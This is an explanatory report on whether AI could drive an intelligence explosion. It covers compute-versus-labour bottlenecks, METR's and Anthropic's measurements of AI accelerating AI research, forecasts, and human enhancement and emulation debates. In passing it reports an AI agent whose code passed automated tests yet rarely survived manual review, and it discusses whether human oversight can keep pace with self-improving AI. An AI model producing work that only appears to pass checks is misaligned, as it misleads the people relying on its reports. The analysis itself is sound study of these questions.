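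Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth could keep accelerating with fixed compute. In this report's symbols, the answer depends on *σ* as follows:

- **Above 1:** growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, just as it would if research needed no compute.
- **Exactly 1:** *λ* multiplied by labour's share of the work has to be greater than *β*, which is harder to achieve.
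- **Below 1:** growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

Even the middle case counts against an explosion. If labour's share is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the relevant ratio is a third of *r*. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

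### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure *σ*. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used much more compute per employee. The more strongly companies respond to such a price change, the easier it must be to replace one input with the other.

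When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the amount of computing, *σ* was 2.58. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. When they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

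The results differ because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest models need a thousand times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs a hundred times as much. If companies move money from staff to computing during this time, they could be taking advantage of the lower price, which suggests that computing can replace staff, or they could be paying more for experiments they can't do without.

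The data aren't enough to settle which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which is one of the things the second calculation needs to measure. They admit that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

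The estimate that favours an explosion isn't very robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that compute and research labour are complements, whereas 2.58 implies that they are substitutes.

Later models have not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do, and how quickly they disappear as AI improves. It deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

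### Can small experiments replace large ones?

A company can test some ideas on smaller models instead of full-size ones. If it can predict the result from a model a thousand times smaller, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their calculation but show that if it stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

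The transformer was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a small scale, so a researcher with only a few chips would have picked the right design, without realising how much it would matter later.

Small experiments contributed to a mistake about how to balance model size against training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches perform about equally well at the scales OpenAI tested and diverge only in larger models.

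Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, led a team that looked at this problem more broadly. Their paper, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. If this pattern continues, small experiments will be best at finding small improvements.

AI researchers could also use less computing power by choosing their experiments better. People often run an experiment because it is quicker than thinking through the question, but that would change if thinking took almost no time. An AI could spend the equivalent of a year considering which of a hundred ideas to test. GovAI adds that some improvements may need no experiments at all, and that better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But that reduction may not help if companies use the spare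 computing power to build larger models, which then need larger tests.

There is also a historical argument that scarce computing power won't hold the process back. Compute per researcher has grown enormously since 2012. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, most of the extra chips should have been wasted for lack of people to use them, and that didn't happen. The argument is weaker if progress depends on full-size experiments, because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips.

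According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, research would still more than triple every year even if it could grow only as fast as compute. But research effort has already been growing at about that rate, so a complete bottleneck would roughly continue the current trend. A bigger acceleration would need AI to speed up chip production as well. Davidson and colleagues model both hardware and software research, and find that automating them quickly enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

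### The sceptics

Thorstad's main objection is that rapid growth would have to last while intelligence rises by many factors of ten. GovAI calculates that making progress ten times as fast takes about eight and a half doublings of efficiency, and *r* must stay above 1 throughout. If *r* started at 1.39 and fell by just 5% with each doubling, it would drop below 1 after seven doublings.

By the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, the efficiency of AI software doubled 12 to 14 times between 2012 and 2023, so Thorstad can't simply assume that ideas will soon run out. But those doublings came as the field added far more people and chips, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without adding chips.

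An experiment by METR supports the sceptics more directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers compete publicly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and a stronger model might well get further before it stalls.

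A feedback loop can exist but be too weak to matter. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making its products and pays $5 million for research that cuts this cost by 3%. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The company can put its savings into more research, but it will never take off. The essay accepts that AI might do better, perhaps doubling the pace of progress for several years, or might only keep the current pace going for longer, as expensive new manufacturing methods have done for chips.

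The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that people misread rising test scores. In *State of play of AI progress*, he describes AI as getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expected AI to become reliable at tasks it used to get right only 1–5% of the time, but not to transform any particular field, including software.

If Lambert is right, adding up gains on many tests exaggerates how much better AI has become at the skills that AI research needs. But AI's progress in mathematics has already contradicted his forecast. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. Mathematics provides unusually clear feedback, and so do some parts of AI research.

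### How strong would the loop have to be?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he thinks that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

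Naam draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reaches a less pessimistic figure. The paper measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. With *r* at 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort if the next doubling is to come as quickly.
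3. This means that each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.
4. Sixteen points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8.
5. Suppose that AI made research four times as productive over those sixteen points, as Anthropic's engineers estimated for their own work. The gain is then about 9% per point.

By this calculation, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and a lower figure would bring the result closer to Naam's. In the same model, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean AI had raised research effort by only 30–65% over those sixteen points. The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about how much AI already helps with research.

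Both figures describe the recent past. The paper predicts that the gain per point will rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. That rise could make a loop that was too weak last year strong enough by next year.

Naam also cites "sharp diminishing returns". On the Epoch index, every extra 15 points takes about ten times as much compute, but nobody knows how much a point is worth. Progress that looks slow on one scale may look exponential on another, as with chess ratings.

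This is a good objection to any argument based on the shape of a curve, but it doesn't affect the estimate of the loop's strength. Changing the scale changes how many points a doubling of efficiency adds, but it also changes how much each point helps research by the inverse proportion, so the two effects cancel out.

### What evidence would settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. A company could randomly give some of its teams more compute than others and compare how many useful improvements each team finds. It could also check how often discoveries made on small models hold up on large ones. But testing an idea at the scale of the largest models costs as much as training one, so very few organisations could do it.

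*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could take an easier first step by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from better data, an intelligence explosion is less likely, unless AI can produce the data itself, as it often can in mathematics and programming.

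Several findings would help to decide between the two sides:

| What to measure | Finding that favours a fast take-off | Finding that favours a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with little compute | They find nearly as many improvements that work at full size | They find far fewer |
| Software progress when growth in chips slows | It continues at the same pace | It slows down too |
| Spending as AI labour gets cheaper | A growing share goes to AI labour | A growing share goes to chips for experiments |
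| Source of past gains | Mostly better algorithms | Mostly data that people had to supply |
| Cost of running the best AI researchers | It falls well below the cost of people | It rises with each generation |

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour and experiments were strong complements, that share should have shrunk as AI labour became cheaper. But the models also became able to do new kinds of work, which would raise spending on them either way. The share probably started out tiny, too, so a better test will be whether it keeps growing once it leaves fewer chips for experiments.

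## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from a slowdown to a 52-fold speedup. Most of these estimates don't conflict, because they measure different things. People often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on a task, the speed of a whole research programme, and the rate at which new models improve.

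### Why the measures come apart

Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, and coding used to take 20 of every 100 hours that its researchers worked.

1. The researchers still have to explain what they want and check the result, so a coding job takes a third of the time it used to, rather than a tenth.
2. The 20 hours of coding shrink to about 7, so work that took 100 hours now takes 87. The staff get 15% more done.
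3. Research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and one can partly replace the other, 15% more labour speeds up the research programme by about 7%.
4. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in capability, and bigger training runs supply the rest. If each supplies half, new models improve about 4% faster than before.

The company in this invented example could truthfully announce that AI writes nearly all its code, even though its models were improving at almost the old rate. A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence by itself that AI research has sped up much. The speedup would be much larger if AI also took over much of the other 80 hours.

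### The 2025 developer trial

The best-known study of how AI affects the time a task takes found that it made people slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have tended to use AI on the tasks that suit it best, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

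In METR (2025), programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. METR also gave an AI agent some of the same jobs to do alone. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR called this a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and it is now out of date. A follow-up trial that began in August 2025 found that programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld tasks where they expected it to help most, so the trial probably missed the largest gains.

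The finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up has held up better than the 19% figure. It still matters because much of the later evidence on AI research comes from asking researchers how much faster they feel.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

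People have argued before about how much code AI writes. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published seven months later, Redwood Research doubted that this was true even at Anthropic. Estimates depend partly on which code they include. Anthropic's leaders have since estimated 90% or more, but they count scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure leaves out.

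The share of merged lines written by AI also doesn't show who chose the task, how long people spent reviewing the result or whether the code was worth having. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so it didn't save the company four years.

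The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line of code is as good and concise as before. That condition is hard to meet, since many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code until late 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument.

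In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. The earlier estimate that the feedback loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be uses this figure. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions.

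In one Anthropic test, a model rewrites a program that trains a small AI so that it runs as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world speed-ups. Real-world gains can be much smaller. For example, AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training software cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

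Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than carrying it out. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This test favored the models because it included only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In 127 other moments when they had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So by spring 2026 AI could catch some bad decisions, but it seldom improved on researchers' good ones.

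The share of research and development that Claude leads comes closer to measuring the whole research programme. GovAI notes that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. That is very fast growth, but it doesn't show how much sooner the work gets done, and Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

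METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and saw figures for test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR didn't ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

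Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal that a computer can grade. They were very uncertain and said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Naam and his critics also used. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

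| Analysis | Growth after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most of the other methods fit the data about equally well, so their wider range is the better guide.

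METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do.

Including unreleased models changes the result considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the usual rate before and after. Adding the company's newest internal models, which outsiders could not have seen by following its releases, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

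### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. On those figures, Anthropic's models are improving at 2 times the old rate, compared with about 1.2 times without AI's help.

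The 80% figure is a guess that METR called substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a number. Readers also can't retrace the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

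The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR's researchers found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. This finding bears directly on economists' continuing dispute about scarce chips, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Working backwards from capability to labour

If AI has doubled the rate at which models improve, it must have increased researchers' output by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation reverses the earlier example of the company whose AI writes 90% of its code:

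1. Training compute did not grow any faster, so better algorithms have to account for all the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in capability, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because METR's estimate is uncertain.
2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in a standard economic model, labour has to rise by the square of that number, so between 4 and 9 times.
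3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra's rough guess is a factor of 10.

She imagines every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less than this, because they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The agreement is not very strong confirmation. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial showed how wrong people can be when they estimate how much AI speeds them up.

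The second step in Cotra's calculation is the weakest, since nobody has managed to measure how well labour can replace compute. With the elasticity of 0.5 used in an earlier example, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic research, while doubling the growth of capabilities would normally require a 2.5-fold increase. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, scarce chips must limit research less than the most pessimistic estimates suggest. A speed-up of only 1.3 times, which METR also considers possible, would be consistent with either a tight limit or a looser one.

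### Salvaggio's criticism

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the researcher and writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that faster progress on tests means AI can drive its own development. He argues that computers can grade the answers to most of the tests and that developers now train models by rewarding answers computers can grade, so scores can rise quickly while other skills that research needs lag behind. He also objects to the redactions, and notes that the report appeared just before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

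Anthropic's public statements seem to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate this. In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

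Salvaggio's point about tests is stronger, and METR largely accepts it by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks. He cites an experiment with less well-specified tasks, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the agents' work. The agents could build the software for a study, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle the question and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

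Anthropic had reported much better results in April 2026, when it gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the company's products.

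These two results are consistent, because the agents did extremely well when they had a score to improve and badly when they had to decide for themselves what counted as success. How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the research has such a score. Anthropic thinks most of it does, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right, apart from rare big ideas such as the transformer.

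METR reported that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits. Seventeen described much the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. One of them thought a model that was very good at coding would already be nearly as good at AI research.

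They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers from the AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers see stronger models, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That last figure can't be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on self-improvement and related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think a subject is important are more likely to write about it and to agree to an interview. The interviews also predate nearly all the evidence from inside Anthropic.

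METR's assessment has since led many people to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Salvaggio cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away. Patel expected this to lead, by 2030, to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

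Forecasts that rely on METR's estimate aren't separate evidence of a speed-up, and if the estimate proves too high, their dates will need to move later.

Other forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up for 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research and gets near-complete automation by about the end of 2027. This assumes that the last part of the work will be as easy to hand over to AI as the first quarter of it. Agents' trouble with open-ended questions gives some reason to doubt that.

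### A stronger loop or a one-off gain?

A new tool can double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. Progress would then continue at the new rate, or slow gradually as ideas got harder to find. In the growth equation, such a tool raises *k* but does not change *p*. A feedback loop strengthens only if each new model helps with research more than the last one did.

METR's comparison can't distinguish a constant speedup from a growing one. A company that works at twice its old pace for a year makes two years' worth of progress, and so does a company whose pace rises steadily over the year from its old rate to three times that rate. METR's main estimate would show both as a doubling, but the second company would start the next year working 50% faster than the first and still accelerating.

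An earlier acceleration shows that AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time models began to reason at length before answering. This reasoning came from a new training method, which developers can introduce only once. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for.

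AI's growing contribution to research is better evidence of a strengthening loop than the overall pace of progress. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that AI could complete under light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Between March and October, the speed-up that staff reported rose from fourfold to twelvefold, though the two polls used different methods and neither is reliable. METR also thinks that AI went from one of several causes of faster progress in late 2025 to the main cause a year later. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate.

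The evidence suggests that each generation of models helps more with building the next. It doesn't show that this help is growing faster than the research is getting harder, which an intelligence explosion would require. GovAI thinks the productivity gains have not reached that threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds.

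Repeating METR's measurement in late 2027 would help settle the question. If the pace were still around twice the old rate, AI's growing help would only just be keeping up with harder problems. A pace of four times the old rate would be difficult to explain without a self-reinforcing loop. The evaluators would need new tests, because Anthropic's best models already score close to the maximum on many current ones.

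## Would there be less to worry about if people could upgrade themselves too?

A round of AI improvement may take months, while most ways of upgrading a person take decades. If people could upgrade themselves more easily, they might not fall so far behind AI. How much this would help depends on how fast people and AI improve and who gets the upgrades.

### Four imagined worlds

Suppose AI is already about as good at research as a person. An upgrade here means any lasting gain in ability or speed, whether or not the architecture changes. For AI, this includes gains from more chips or more copies.

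| Who can upgrade | Could a runaway loop start? | Who falls behind? | Could oversight keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No, though tools and knowledge would still improve | Nobody | Yes |
| Only AI | Yes, if returns are high enough | Everyone | Only if each round is slow |
| Only people | In principle, but most rounds would take decades | People without access, and older generations | Probably |
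| Both | Yes, and AI would probably lead it | People who don't upgrade, and perhaps those who do | Only if people improve nearly as fast as AI |

A world where neither people nor AI can upgrade would be harder to reach than it sounds. Developers would have to stop adding chips, running more copies and training their models further, as well as give up new architectures.

If people could upgrade themselves but AI couldn't, intelligence might still rise a long way. Hanson argued that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superhuman intelligence anyway, so there was nothing special about AI doing it. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers said this ignores how long it would take. At the Flynn effect's pace of three points a decade, people would gain about 90 IQ points in 300 years. That would put them well above today's level, but not nearly as far above us as we are above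 mice. Each generation would also have decades to get to know the next one and make rules for it.

If both could upgrade, people would have to improve about as fast as AI to keep up. Suppose AI doubles its ability every year, and compare people who double theirs every 25 years with people who somehow manage it every two:

| Years | AI | People doubling every 25 years | People doubling every 2 years |
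|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 32 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1.7 | 1,024 |

If people improved half as fast as AI and became a thousand times as able in twenty years, AI would by then be a thousand times as able as they were. These rates are invented, but the gap would widen at any rates as long as AI improved faster than people.

### Keeping up by using what AI discovers

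Many people in Silicon Valley expect humans to keep up by merging with AI, according to a news article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted. It quotes the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who told a TED audience in 2026 that people would come to accept brain chips much as they accepted smartphones. He said those who held out would eventually give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with".

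This hope combines the idea that people will use AI as a tool with the separate idea that they will put AI's methods into their own brains.

AI tools already help people a great deal, but a tool can improve without its user improving. Suppose an AI does nine hours of work on a project and a person then spends an hour checking it. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole job takes about an hour and five minutes, and the person accounts for 92% of that time. Skipping the check would then make the work about twelve times as fast. As the tool improves, keeping a person involved slows the work by a larger factor.

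Putting an AI's method into a brain is much harder. Professional go players have improved by studying moves that AI discovered, but they can't copy the way the program finds those moves, because nobody can examine thousands of positions a second in their head. Likewise, no one knows how to make brain cells run a better transformer, which is a set of instructions for a computer.

AI might instead discover upgrades for human brains, such as a drug or an implant. It could perhaps design one in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on people and wait to see whether it harmed them. Adults may also be hard to upgrade. In his 2023 comment on human enhancement, Shulman pointed out that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development.

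Shulman was answering *We have to Upgrade* (McCaleb, 2023), in which the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that people have no good future unless they become superintelligent too. He estimated that the upgrades were about 15 years away and that people would lose control of AI in about six. He wanted more research on brain-computer interfaces to close the gap. One reader replied that even if someone already had a method that worked on chimpanzees, adapting and testing it for humans would probably take 15 years.

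Shulman thought the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. Like Bostrom, he doubted that a faster connection to a computer would help much. Enhancement could still help people make better decisions early on, while they were in charge. For example, a brain interface that worked as a reliable lie detector might let American and Chinese leaders confirm that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty.

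Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour human enhancement but don't expect it to keep pace with AI either. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with "No". They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to race the Model T. They say a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but people would build the racing car first.

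The analogy only illustrates their view, but the fact that each round of improvement takes longer for people than for AI supports it. People can reasonably hope to keep up if AI improves slowly. In a fast take-off, they could keep up only with an upgrade that made their own rounds about as short as AI's, and brain emulation is the only serious candidate.

### When the minds that take off are human

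Brain emulations would be human minds running as software, so people could copy them and speed them up. This makes them a good test of whether an intelligence explosion requires an artificial kind of mind.

Hanson thought it did not. In *Emulations Go Foom*, part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, he expected events to go roughly like this:

1. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try to build an emulation.
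2. One group gets a sane and cooperative emulation working. Its closest rivals are probably no more than about a year behind.
3. The group finds shortcuts that make the emulation perhaps a thousand times cheaper to run, after which savings get harder to find.
4. When an emulation costs less than a skilled worker's wages, companies start selling emulated labour. Regulators and customers may take months or years to accept it.
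5. Emulations come to do most of the world's work, including designing better chips and better emulations. The economy settles into a much faster rate of growth.

Every worker in this scenario is a copy of someone who had a human childhood. The growth comes from making the copies cheaper, faster and more numerous, all of which leaves the architecture of their minds fixed.

Yudkowsky objected that this was "more of the same but faster", not an intelligence explosion. He also doubted that anyone could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without understanding them well enough to write an AI from scratch. He argued that anyone who could do it without driving the emulations insane could also make them more intelligent. These objections are about what to call the process and how hard it would be, and they don't make emulations safer. If human minds could be copied and sped up this easily,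 they would raise much the same worry about speed as AI does.

### Would one group pull ahead?

Shulman, who contributed to the same debate, thought growth could be even more sudden than Hanson expected. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can use its own product to do its research. Shulman described the result with three quantities:

- *s* is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research.
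- *h* is the amount of hardware it has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows.

Knowledge then grows at the rate *ds/dt = h × e*. If a project with 5,000 human staff got enough hardware for 5 million emulations, it would accumulate years of research a thousand times as fast. Much of that effort would be duplicated, so progress would speed up by less. With the earlier example's value of 0.6 for *λ*, it would still be about 63 times as fast.

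Shulman also argued that steady growth would need a finely balanced relationship between *e* and *s*, and a different one for each amount of hardware. This is true only if growth has to happen at one particular speed. If *e* doubles whenever *s* does, growth is exponential with any amount of hardware, and ten times as much hardware makes each doubling take a tenth as long. The jump comes from suddenly getting far more hardware and doesn't require growth to keep accelerating afterwards.

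Hanson and Shulman both expected explosive growth, but they disagreed about whether a single project could use it to dominate everyone else. Their main disagreements were about secrecy, loyalty and money.

Hanson thought information would leak between projects, as it had between farmers and between industrialists, so nobody could stay far ahead. Shulman answered that companies and armies often keep secrets for months. If emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, a three-month lead would give them 250 years of working time.

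Shulman imagined a project that could keep its copies loyal by copying only a few trusted people, testing the copies thoroughly, and regularly replacing them with saved versions before their values changed. In a later paper on groups of emulations, he suggested that members might consent to deletion after a limited time for the same reason. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight and political movements split into factions. He also expected companies to copy the people who would earn the most money rather than the most loyal ones.

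Hanson argued that a project using its own emulations for research would give up the income from renting them out, so the research wouldn't be free. He added that rivals could invest in research too. Shulman replied that only the leader would know how to run emulations cheaply, so it would get far more research for each dollar. It could earn money without revealing its secret by having emulations write books and computer games to sell online. But he thought it more likely that a government would take over the project and give it a large share of the country's computers.

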